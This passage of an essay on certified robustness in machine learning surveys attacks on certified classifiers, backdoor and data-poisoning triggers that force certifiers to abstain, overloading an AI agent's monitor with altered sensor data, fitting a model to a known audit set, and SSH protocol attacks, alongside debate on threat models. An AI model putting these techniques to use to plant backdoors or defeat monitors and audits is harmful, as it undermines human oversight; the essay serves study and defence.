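On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 91% of images, with a median l₂ distance of 0.83. Projected gradient descent, the standard many-step attack, succeeded on 92%, with a median of 0.92. The new attack found the smallest change of all the methods tested for 87% of the images it fooled, and took about half a second per image instead of two. On ImageNet, its median was far smaller than the standard attack's (1.14 compared with 2.05), but it succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82%. The two medians are calculated over different sets of images, so part of the gap may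 come from the new attack failing on the harder ones.

None of these attacks contradicts a certificate. The typical successful change on CIFAR-10 was 56% larger than the certified radius of the original picture. The harm is that the attacker finds successful changes closer to that radius, and finds them faster. Cullen's team treat a smaller change as harder to detect, which is reasonable when comparing two changes of the same kind. The Shadow Attack shows that size is a poor guide to detectability when the changes are of different kinds.

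One recommended defence is to keep certificates secret and publish only the predicted label. Withholding the radius alone isn't enough, since anyone who knows σ and the estimated label probabilities can calculate it, and the attack still outperformed rival attacks when σ was estimated. Secrecy doesn't stop a white-box attacker, who can run the certification procedure independently. It also deprives honest users of the radius, which they need to judge how much protection a particular answer has.

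### Forcing a system to abstain

Many certified systems check each input as it arrives and use the model's answer only if they can certify it. Otherwise the model abstains and a fallback, such as a simpler program or a person, takes over. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker can trigger the fallback.

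The attacker needs to influence the model's training and later add a trigger to inputs. In the experiments, the trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner. An attacker who supplies the finished model can train it so that, whenever the square is present, the bounds on different labels overlap and the certifier fails. An attacker who can only contribute training data adds pictures that contain the square and have random labels. The model can't learn a stable answer for these pictures, so its margins on them shrink.

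Both versions left the model's performance on ordinary pictures almost unchanged, which makes the attack hard to notice before deployment. For an MNIST network trained to be certifiable at an l∞ radius of 0.03, the certifier normally succeeded on 96.5% of pictures with the square. That rate fell to 17.0% when the attacker had trained the model, and to 45.9% when the attacker had only added poisoned pictures amounting to 1% of the training data. The largest drop across all experiments was 95 percentage points, and existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect.

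The data-poisoning version didn't always make the certifier abstain. At a radius of 0.05, the certifier still certified 93.6% of the pictures with the square. But the poisoned networks averaged 8.8% accuracy on such pictures across the five radii tested, so most of the certificates at 0.05 must have been for wrong labels.

What abstention costs depends on the fallback. If a model abstains on a share *a* of its inputs, the average cost per input is

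c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. If the model takes 1 unit of time and a person classifies the inputs on which it abstains, the abstention rates from the MNIST example, 3.5% before the attack and 83% after it, raise the average time per input from 36 units to 831. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertified ones to human reviewers. An attacker who hides the trigger in a widely used software library could overwhelm the reviewers and delay everyone's updates. A sticker on a traffic sign could also make self-driving cars hand control back to their drivers.

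An attacker may not need access to the training. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor refers a case to people when the sensor data look unlike anything in its reference set, much as a robustness certifier abstains, though it isn't one. An attacker who altered incoming sensor readings could force it to refer 96.1% of cases.

These attacks do less damage than a spoofed certificate. The agent in *ConfGuard* took no wrong action, and a sudden rise in referrals alerts the operator. But the harm also depends on whether a person can respond in time. An app store can wait a day for its reviewers, but a driver who has stopped paying attention may not be ready to take the wheel. An operator under pressure may also switch the certifier off to clear the backlog, which would expose the system to the attacks the certifier was meant to stop.

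### The word "guarantee"

In their 2025 paper, Cullen and his co-authors argue that the greatest danger may be how people understand certificates. Researchers present them as guarantees that hold whatever the attacker does, but they cover only small changes as measured by one distance. Someone who deploys a model and believes the broader claim may see no need for other security measures. Cullen's group warns that certificates may then provide more "security theater" than security.

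A certificate at an l₂ radius of 0.5 still rules out every attack within that radius, and the attacks outside it were possible anyway. Cullen and colleagues accept this but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit, because people will neglect other defences and stop improving the model. They also respond to the objection that certificates are still a research topic for technical users, who know the limits. They argue that less technical colleagues and customers will hear about the guarantee too, but not its conditions.

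Neither side can settle this by argument, because it depends on what people do. If a company adds certification and changes nothing else, the reply is right, except that certification reduces accuracy and takes computing time. If the company also cuts back on human review because the model is "guaranteed", it may end up less secure than before. Cullen's team do not measure how often this happens. They call for studies of users' expectations like those on differential privacy, which have examined how people's beliefs about a privacy guarantee affect their behaviour.

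No one appears to have published a study of what users believe about robustness certificates. The nearest evidence concerns software that developers have proved correct. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) gave ten people a password manager in which a green icon marked the verified features. Six correctly named the password generator and the storage as verified. Three thought the whole product was verified, one because the icon appeared in several places. Cullen's team fear this kind of overreading. However, the sample was very small, and Carreira's team suspect that their own explanation led participants to confuse verification with security.

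Carreira and colleagues also surveyed 200 people about what would make them more willing to use a password manager. Of these, 86.5% said it would help if the product was "mathematically correct", which the survey explained as being as trustworthy as a mathematical proof. About a third of the respondents who valued this gave the mathematics itself as a reason, and one wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". But respondents were easily impressed by other assurances too. For example, 76.5% said they would be more willing to use a product certified by the "Password Manager Security Group", an organisation the researchers had made up. The survey recorded only stated preferences, so it doesn't show whether people who trust a proof take fewer precautions elsewhere.

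## Whether "outside the threat model" makes a claim unfalsifiable

The Shadow Attack fooled certified classifiers without contradicting a single certificate, because its changes exceeded the certified radius. A defender can give the same answer about rotated pictures, recoloured pictures and anything else attackers come up with. A sceptic might conclude that nothing could ever count against a claim of certified robustness. The argument runs as follows:

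1. A robustness claim covers only the attacks in its threat model.
2. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender can declare it outside the threat model.
3. An attack outside the threat model doesn't count against the claim.
4. Therefore no successful attack counts against the claim, which makes it unfalsifiable.

### Testing the argument

A robustness claim can be false even though it covers only some attacks. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" doesn't cover mountain tops, but measuring the boiling point on a beach could refute it. Cryptographers limit their claims in this way on purpose. According to *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?* in Communications of the ACM, before the 1980s they considered a scheme secure until someone broke it. In the newer approach, called provable security, they first define a security model, which specifies the attacks the scheme should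 withstand. They then prove that anyone who could carry out such an attack could also solve a mathematical problem they assume is too hard to solve.

A defender cannot always dismiss an attack as out of scope. Suppose a developer claims robustness within an l∞ distance of 8/255, and a critic presents an original and an altered picture in which no colour value differs by more than 6/255. Anyone can subtract one picture from the other and confirm that the change is within the claimed distance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner kept to the published distances when they attacked nine defences in 2018, so the developers could not say that the attacks were out of scope.

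*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes an attack on Bluetooth that also stayed within the stated threat model. To agree on a secret key, two Bluetooth devices each send the other a point on a curve, given by two coordinates, x and y. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure against an intruder who alters the messages. Nine years later Biham and Neumann broke it by replacing both y-coordinates with zero. The six-digit numbers still matched because the devices calculated them from the x-coordinates alone. Each device had a 50% chance of arriving at a key of zero, so with a probability of 25% both used a key that the intruder knew. The threat model included intruders who alter messages, so nobody could dismiss the attack as out of scope.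 The proof didn't apply to the devices because Lindell had analysed a different version of the protocol, in which the check used the whole point and would have exposed the change.

A certified robustness claim is falsifiable even when it is true, because it rules out a *possible* observation, a picture inside the ball with a different label. If the ball contains no such picture, every successful attack comes from outside it. The sceptic's second premise is tempting because the defender can then correctly answer every attack with "outside the threat model".

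An out-of-scope attack does not refute the mathematical or implementation claims, but it does count against the security claim. A defender who replies that a real attack was outside the threat model preserves the theorem but concedes that attackers do something the model left out. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if "the claim" means the theorem in one step of the argument and the system's security in the next. A company could make the same switch by promising customers security and then defending only the theorem after an attack. The complaint would then be fair, but the fault would lie with the company's promise.

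### Rescues before and after an attack

A defender can blame a failure on any of several assumptions because nobody can test a security claim on its own. The claim assumes that the certificate is true, the program matches the theorem, attackers stay inside the perturbation set and the original answers are right. If the system fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Herley and van Oorschot illustrate it with a fossil rabbit in Precambrian rock, which would refute the theory of evolution only if geologists had dated the rock correctly and understood how fossils form.

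Blaming one of the other assumptions is often right. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper accepted an added assumption only if it made the theory easier to test. An unknown planet in a particular part of the sky meets this rule, because a telescope could have shown nothing there, whereas an unknown influence on Uranus is too vague to test.

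The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a series of changes to a theory by a similar standard. He called the series progressive if it led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if it only explained away failures. He applied similar thinking to mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations*. According to Euler's formula, the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to insist that a hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron. A better one is to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make it an explicit condition of the theorem. Both responses exclude the hollow cube, but the second also explains why the formula fails for it and shows which other shapes to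 exclude.

The same distinction applies to a developer who has claimed robustness at 8/255 and then learns of a successful attack:

- If the attack changed some values by 12 levels, it was already out of scope when the developer published the claim. Pointing this out rescues nothing.
- If the attack changed values by at most 6 levels and the developer replies that real attackers wouldn't know the network's parameters, the reply is monster-barring, unless the original claim included that condition.
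- If the developer withdraws the claim and makes a new one at 4/255, the old claim has failed. The new one rules out less, but critics can test it.

The hardest disputes concern conditions that nobody wrote down. Herley and van Oorschot quote the security researcher John McLean, who complained in 1987 that the field's inadequate foundations were "shielded from adversity by appeals to implicit assumptions" and added that people disagreed about what those assumptions were. If the scope was never written down, a defender may sincerely remember always excluding the attack, and a critic can't show otherwise.

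### When nobody has the original

Deciding whether an attack lay inside the ball requires measuring how far the attacker moved the input, but the operator of a deployed system usually has only the input that arrived.

Suppose a filter for banned pictures labels an upload "permitted" and certifies that label at an l₂ radius of 0.64. A user later reports that the picture is banned. If the certificate is true, the filter also permits every picture within 0.64 of the upload. Either the attacker started from a picture the filter would have blocked and changed it by more than 0.64, or the filter would have permitted the original too. The certificate is consistent with both explanations, so the wrong label alone can't count against it.

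The operator can still test the certificate without the original, by searching the ball around the upload for a picture that the filter labels differently. But the operator needs the original to test the assumption that attackers move pictures by no more than, say, 0.5. Without originals, the operator can attribute any single failure to an ordinary mistake by the filter, so the assumption could be false for years without anyone finding out. The sceptic's charge is strongest here, although the obstacle is missing evidence rather than the logic of the claim.

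Sometimes the operator can recover the original, for example when the attacker started from a well-known photograph. But a malicious program written from scratch has no original, so it makes no sense to ask whether the attack stayed within ε. A company can collect some of the missing evidence by hiring testers who attack the live system and keep their originals, but their attacks show what is possible, not what criminals do.

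### SSH after its security proof

Cryptographers have faced attacks from outside a proof's scope for much longer. One well-documented case is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) proved that slightly modified versions of SSH's encryption were secure. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) showed how to recover text from SSH connections. The same technique would work against the obvious implementation of one of the versions that had been proved secure.

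SSH sends data in packets. The first four bytes of a packet give its length, in encrypted form, and a code at the end reveals any tampering. The receiver has to decrypt the length first, because otherwise it can't tell where the packet ends. The attack takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker records an encrypted block from the connection and sends it again as the start of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as the packet's length.
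3. The attacker sends random blocks until the server has received that much data, checks the code and reports an error.
4. The amount of data sent reveals the 32 bits.

These aren't yet the original text, because the encryption method (CBC mode) combines each block of text with the encrypted block before it. The attacker has seen the encrypted blocks that came before the target in both positions, so one more step recovers the text:

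original text = decrypted length ⊕ preceding block now ⊕ preceding block originally

The symbol ⊕ stands for adding two strings of bits without carrying, and the formula uses the first 32 bits of each block.

In this simple form the attack always succeeds, but it takes about 134 million blocks on average. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software at the time, rejected implausible lengths, which cut the chance of success to about 1 in 262,000, and each attempt broke the connection. The attack therefore did more damage to the proof's reputation than to most users, though software that kept reconnecting and sending the same password would give an attacker many attempts.

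The 2002 security model left out the different ways in which decryption can fail, and also the fact that the amount of data the server waits for depends on what it has just decrypted. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) wrote that the attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis, and they proved a different SSH mode secure in a model that includes attackers who deliver a packet in pieces. Cryptographers could instead have replied that nobody had promised security against such attackers. Paterson and Watson chose the better of Lakatos's two responses, since they found the hidden condition and dealt with it openly.

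The wider model also needed correcting. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues extended a later version of it and proved three newer modes secure. They also found that OpenSSH's repair still allowed a related attack that measures time instead of counting bytes. Repairs also spread slowly, and their internet scan in late 2015 found more than a million servers still open to the 2009 attack.

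Researchers then broke two of the three newer modes with the *Terrapin Attack* (2023). Both ends of an SSH connection count packets to detect missing ones. The attacker inserts optional messages before encryption begins, which makes the counters disagree, and then deletes the same number of packets from the start of the encrypted channel. The counters then match again, so neither end detects the loss. An earlier proof had assumed that both counters start at zero, which is false for the affected modes. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026) extends the security models once more to include attacks on the counters.

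In each round, an attack refuted the belief that a proof had covered everything that mattered, and researchers changed the model in response. Calling the attack "outside the model" didn't protect that belief from evidence. But the repeated corrections show that a proof in the current model is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that nobody has yet thought to include.

### Timing and the seL4 proof

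Spectre, which read secrets through small differences in timing, breached the confidentiality that researchers had proved for the seL4 kernel. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) presents this as an "unknown unknown", a requirement that people recognised only after an attack. That is true of Spectre's method, but not of timing in general. Koblitz and Menezes note that side channels, such as timing and power consumption, have mattered in cryptography since at least the 1940s. The seL4 team's 2013 paper on the proof also discussed covert channels that the proof did not cover, so the team did not invent the exclusion of timing as an excuse after Spectre.

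Even so, someone who heard only that researchers had proved seL4 confidential would have believed something false. Most people could not realistically correct that belief by reading the proof. Böhme says that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand another seL4 proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

Widening the scope is also harder for seL4 than it was for SSH. The missing requirement, that secrets must not affect how long anything takes, is simple to put in words, but a proof needs a precise version. Böhme explains that one could stop the processor from working ahead on choices that depend on secrets, which deals with Spectre. One could also make the use of fast memory independent of secrets, which deals with a related attack called Meltdown. But these rules cover only some of the shortcuts that processors take, and future processors will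 take others. An attacker can obey every precise rule and still defeat its purpose. Norm balls, used as a stand-in for "changes that nobody would notice", have the same weakness.

### An audit that the company could see in advance

Fixing the scope in advance prevents excuses, but it also lets a dishonest party see where it can safely misbehave. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with cryptographic audits of AI models. In its main example, an insurance company wants to keep its model secret while an auditor checks whether the model judges claims accurately. The company publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing one particular model. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed model scores well on the auditor's test cases, without revealing anything else about the model. Customers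 can later check that the company still uses the same model.

In some proposed audits, the company can see the test cases before it commits to its model. Suppose the company saves money by denying claims. It builds a training set from the audit cases with their correct answers, and surrounds each case with near-copies that differ slightly in one feature and are labelled "deny". It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, on this set in the ordinary way. The tree answers every audit case correctly, but Luck and colleagues prove that it approves a claim only if the claim is almost identical to one of the audit cases.

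Luck and colleagues also built models that gave wrong answers outside the audit instead of always denying claims. One attack produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data from the same source. Comparing the training data with the audit data wouldn't necessarily expose the fraud, because the company can add copies of the audit cases until a standard statistical test finds no difference. They judged six of nine published audit schemes at least partly vulnerable. For three of these six, the weakness depends on the auditor using public test data.

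They stress that the earlier cryptography was technically correct. The proofs established that a particular model scored well on a particular dataset. But the auditor wanted to know how the model would treat customers, and no proof about those test cases could show that on its own.

Reversing the order fixes this. The company seals its model before the auditor draws the test cases, so the cases are a fair sample. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and draws 10,000 fresh cases. If the auditor accepts any model that gets up to 7% of them wrong, the chance of accepting one whose true error rate is above 9% is less than one in a thousand.

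This doesn't fix every audit. In one scheme, a company proves that it trained its model by a method that protects the privacy of each record. But the company also supplies the records, so it can include one person's record many times, and the method adds only enough noise to hide a single copy. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records to prevent such copying, but they leave an efficient version to future research.

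### Assumptions that a contest could refute

Cryptographers also classify assumptions by how someone could refute them. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor asked whether one could turn an assumption into a public contest in which a referee draws a random challenge, anyone may answer, and the referee checks the answer. Roughly, the assumption is falsifiable if someone could win the contest exactly when the assumption is false.

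The assumption that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently suits such a contest. If the referee publishes 8,051 and someone answers "83 × 97", the referee can check the answer with one multiplication. Real challenges use numbers with hundreds of digits, but their answers are still easy to check.

Naor distinguished three grades of falsifiability by how much work the referee must do. In the strongest grade, the work stays manageable even if the assumption concerns attacks that succeed very rarely. In the middle grade, the work grows steeply as success becomes rarer. In the weakest, the referee may have to repeat the winner's whole attack. Some assumptions don't meet even the weakest grade. One is the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which holds that anyone who can produce a certain pair of related numbers must also know a secret number behind them. To refute it, a critic would have to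 show that some program produces such pairs although no method could extract the secret from it, and a simple answer to a challenge can't show this.

A claim that a network's label is constant within ε of a given picture fits Naor's contest well. The referee publishes the network and the picture, and a contestant wins by returning an altered picture that is within ε and has a different label. To check an entry, the referee subtracts one picture from the other and runs the network once on the altered picture, or takes a vote over noisy copies of it if the certificate comes from randomized smoothing.

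Unlike the assumption about factoring, which covers everyone whatever their motives, "attackers stay within ε" must be an assumption about what attackers will do, because anyone can exceed ε by swapping one picture for another. No calculation could refute it. If it is meant as a limit on all attackers, a single real attacker who exceeded ε would refute it, but someone would have to catch the attack and find the original picture. The assumption can also be true one year and false the next, because attackers may change their methods.

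A defender can make the assumption about attackers easier to test by giving a reason for it. For example, large changes to a picture may be useless to an attacker if moderators look at every picture and reject any that are visibly altered. Researchers can test this by showing moderators altered pictures and counting how many they reject.

### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes, two mathematicians who have criticised provable security since 2004, call the term an oxymoron because communications security can never be certain. They would prefer "argument" to "proof", because people feel free to question an argument but a proof intimidates anyone outside a small group of specialists. They fear that a proof discourages further study of a protocol. But they think proofs are useful too. Writing one forces researchers to be precise, and a proof that rules out some attacks lets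 testers concentrate on others. Attackers also benefit, because they learn which attacks to avoid.

Their earlier paper, *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), argues that even elegant definitions of security leave out many types of attack. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), in *Provable Security in the Real World*, agree that attacks outside the scope of a protocol's proof can break it. Paterson and Watson had helped to break SSH, but the three are more forgiving. In passages that Herley and van Oorschot quote, they reply that no science offers an absolute guarantee and that sciences evolve. They worry that practitioners who treat proofs as absolute guarantees will lose confidence in the whole approach after an attack.

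The two camps also disagree about whether such attacks are really out of scope. Koblitz and Menezes, as Herley and van Oorschot quote them, attribute one failure to "a clever variant on the same type of attack" that the proof was supposed to exclude. The SSH case shows how both sides can have a point. The 2002 proof promised security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker sends encrypted messages of their choosing and observes what happens. The 2009 attack was one of these as the term is ordinarily understood, but it fell outside the formal definition, which didn't let the attacker see how much data the server was waiting for. A precise scope can therefore still mislead readers who know only its name, and "robust to small changes" carries the same risk.

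Herley and van Oorschot reject any claim that a real system is provably secure, since a rigorous deduction from an uncertain premise doesn't give a rigorous guarantee. They still value proofs because a proof "concentrates doubt on the assumptions", which gives investigators fewer places to look if a system fails. Their example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which relies on a few well-understood assumptions. After reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised it, Adrian and colleagues could work out where the weakness probably lay.

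A certificate concentrates doubt on the assumptions that are left, and how much this helps depends on what they are. In cryptography, the remaining doubt often concerns a mathematical problem that experts have tried for decades to solve. For a robustness certificate, much of the doubt concerns how far attackers will go. There is little evidence that they will stay within the certified limit, and the Shadow Attack has already shown that larger changes can work.

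Böhme is more optimistic about closing the gap between a formal guarantee and the real system. He accepts that the guarantee may fail for the real system, but argues that researchers can keep narrowing the gap by collecting counterexamples. His cycle of attacks and repairs, which he calls vulnerability-guided hardening, continues after researchers have a proof. When an attack on the real system succeeds, they first change the assumptions, the security requirements or the method of proof until the analysis detects the attack in the unchanged software. They then repair the software and prove it secure again.

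This order guards against monster-barring. Suppose a rotated picture gets past a certified filter. The developers could add rotated pictures to the training data and leave the certificate as it was, but the next rotated picture to succeed would again be out of scope. Under Böhme's procedure, they would first add rotations to the perturbation set. The old filter would then lose its certificate for that picture, and the developers would have to certify the new filter against the larger set.

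Böhme presents this as resolving a divide between proof and observation that Herley and van Oorschot consider insurmountable. They disagree less than this suggests, since he doesn't promise a guarantee either. He compares security tools to fishing nets that some fish will always slip through. SSH partly supports his optimism, because cryptographers used the wider models to prove that newer modes withstand attacks like the one from 2009. But the Terrapin attack later broke two of those modes, and nobody can measure how much of the gap remains. Certified classifiers face an extra difficulty, because enlarging the perturbation set usually reduces accuracy.

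The procedure also needs people to look for attacks and report them. Böhme warns that a system may appear secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it, and recommends paying outsiders for successful attacks. For a certified classifier, such a reward could also solve the problem of the missing original if entrants had to submit both the original picture and the altered one.

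## The charge that assumed attackers are too weak

Most research on defences assumes an attacker who receives a randomly drawn picture and may change it only within a small norm ball. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers that used these rules, many of them motivated by security. They argued that most of this work studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern, because few real attackers have a reason to stay within the limit. The criticism has some weight because Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to introduce the norm-ball test.

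### Five action spaces

Gilmer's team classify attackers by their action space, meaning the inputs they are free to submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed in ways no human could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
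| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems genuine to a person | Giving a voice assistant a disguised command |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required payload | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Two attackers on the same website can belong in different rows. Someone who wants to humiliate a particular person with a compromising photograph has to keep that person recognisable, while a troll who just wants to post something obscene can try one picture after another.

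The team looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found none. Subtlety often helps an attacker, because a change nobody notices is easier to deny and may keep working longer. But an attacker who can't succeed subtly can make a larger change or start from a different input.

### A pirated boxing match and a voice assistant

Suppose someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid for it. The streaming site runs a program that detects copyrighted broadcasts and shuts down streams that contain them. The pirate has to alter the video enough to evade the program while keeping the fight watchable. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate obvious changes that pirates already use, such as cropping, a larger background or a recording of a television screen.

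These changes are very large when measured by a norm. A black border 16 pixels wide on a 224-by-224 colour frame replaces 39,936 colour values. If those values averaged half of full brightness, the border moves the frame by an l₂ distance of at least 0.5 × √39,936, or about 100. The largest radius in the earlier comparison of certificates was 1.0, about a hundred times smaller.

In the second scenario, an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or television advertisement to make a device such as an Amazon Echo unlock a security system or buy something. This attacker does have a reason for restraint, because someone in the room might become suspicious. But the scenario works only if someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken confirmation probably doesn't mind a strange noise either, and is then unconstrained.

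Researchers have attacked speech recognition both with noises that people can't understand and with recordings 99% similar to an innocent one. Only the second kind resembles a small-perturbation attack. Whether a listener would find such a recording less suspicious than a short burst of noise depends on the surroundings. The attacker could also compose an innocent-sounding clip from scratch, and then there would be no original to measure a distance from. The simplest defence may be for the device to notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which doesn't involve the classifier.

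### Where a limit is realistic

A limit on how much an attacker can change an input is justified when the attacker's task enforces it. Gilmer's team exempt a study of spam filters that limits how many features an attacker changes, because it gives a realistic reason for the limit. They also praise Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling words typical of spam and built a filter to withstand this. Spammers need readers to understand the message, so they can't scramble it completely.

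The usual examples in the defence literature are less convincing. In one, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. In another, a driver alters a licence plate to fool a traffic camera. The driver has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car. But a misread plate may lead to human review, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable in any photograph would be more useful.

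Malware shows most clearly why the choice of limit matters. Some defences assume that an attacker will change only a few of the features that the detector examines. But the attacker needs the program to keep working and does not care how many features change. In his slides *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini writes that for malware, "Lp perturbations don't matter", and he urges researchers to study real systems for content filtering, malware detection and ad blocking.

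Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after using inside access to examine deployed systems with millions of users. They found that nothing restricts the most relevant attackers to small changes, and that many couldn't make such precise changes anyway. Much cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found came from how ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

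### Attackers who ignore the ball

An attacker may not need to alter pictures at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Training for robustness often makes this easier, because it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. With random CIFAR-10 pictures, an attacker would need about five attempts on average to find an error in the network that Melis and co-authors trained for certification, and about nine for the network it imitated.

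Goodfellow dissents from part of this argument. He points out that some errors are rare among ordinary inputs but easy for an attacker to find and repeat. He would therefore weigh accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attackers are likely to appear. If a defence loses c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points under attack, it pays off when the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

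c / (c + g)

In one evaluation he co-authored, this threshold was 7.1% for a defended model, so the model gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost when not attacked. But g depends on the attack used to measure it, and the gain may disappear if real attackers use another method.

Gilmer's team tested a network by Madry and others that had resisted every attack on MNIST within an l∞ radius of 0.3. They let the attacker change the background as much as necessary, but not the digit or the pixels close to it. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, though the digits remained readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, typically within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network.

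They recommend that researchers either study a realistic attacker on a real system or give a reason other than security for studying small changes. Anyone claiming a security benefit should explain where the attacker's starting inputs come from and why any loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable.

### Small perturbations as a test case

Defenders of the norm ball accept much of this. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited", but value it because it is precise enough to define what researchers are measuring. Researchers can also test millions of altered pictures without asking people to label them, by counting every picture within a small distance of a panda picture as a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018, according to Gilmer's team, the best solutions were mostly optimised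 for the test itself and didn't seem to carry over.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the fullest defence in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They argue that nobody can formally specify "similar in meaning" for pictures in general. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless. They also argue that methods developed for norm balls help with other changes. For example, researchers can limit the angle of rotation and certify every rotation within that limit, even though the rotated versions of a picture don't form a norm ball in pixel space.

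Small perturbations also matter for reasons unrelated to attackers. If the worst change in a set can't make a model fail, no accidental change in that set can either. Mangal's group add that a model that changes its answer because of a meaningless pattern must be relying on something no person would consider relevant. They also cite evidence that robust models are easier to interpret and adapt better to new tasks. Carlini recalls in his slides that work on small perturbations began as a study of how networks generalise, while other researchers were already studying security. These are good reasons for the research, and Gilmer's team accept reasons of this kind, but none of them shows that a certified model is harder for a real attacker to defeat.

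### Is robustness to small changes necessary?

A common compromise is that robustness to small changes is necessary for security but not enough. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard, calls it "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness", and Mangal's group call it a minimal requirement. Whether this is true depends on what "security" means.

If a secure model is one that no input can fool, the statement is true by definition. An adversarial example inside the ball is an input, so a model that it fools isn't secure. The same reasoning covers any attacker whose options include the whole ball:

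if B ⊆ S, then robust on S implies robust on B

B is the ball and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. The pirate controls the video file and can adjust every colour value slightly, so S contains B. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't adjust every pixel the camera records, and someone who alters a malicious program at random may break it. For these attackers S doesn't contain B, so a failure inside the ball doesn't prove that they can cause it.

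If security means that no harm occurs, the statement becomes the kind of necessity claim that Herley showed can't be refuted. Mangal's group note that companies keep deploying models vulnerable to adversarial examples and that few have adopted certified defences. These observations neither refute nor support the claim.

Carlini and colleagues make the more useful claim that a model which isn't robust to small perturbations will "almost certainly" lack robustness under more realistic threat models too. Researchers can test this by looking for models that do badly against small perturbations but well against more realistic attacks.

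### Tests on unforeseen attacks

Gilmer's team had suggested keeping whole families of changes out of training and using them for testing. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built such a test from six attacks. One uses the l₁ distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The others warp the picture, alter its JPEG compression, or cover parts of it with fog, snow or a striped texture. For each attack, the attacker searches for the most damaging version. The most effective snow attacks used fainter flakes than random snowfall.

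The score for one attack compares a model's accuracy with that of models trained against that attack, over six attack strengths. A score of 100 means the model does equally well without that training. The unforeseen score averages the six results. The table gives scores for models trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with radii on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against l∞ attacks | Unforeseen score |
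|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l∞, radius 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| l∞, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l∞, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l∞, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l₂, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

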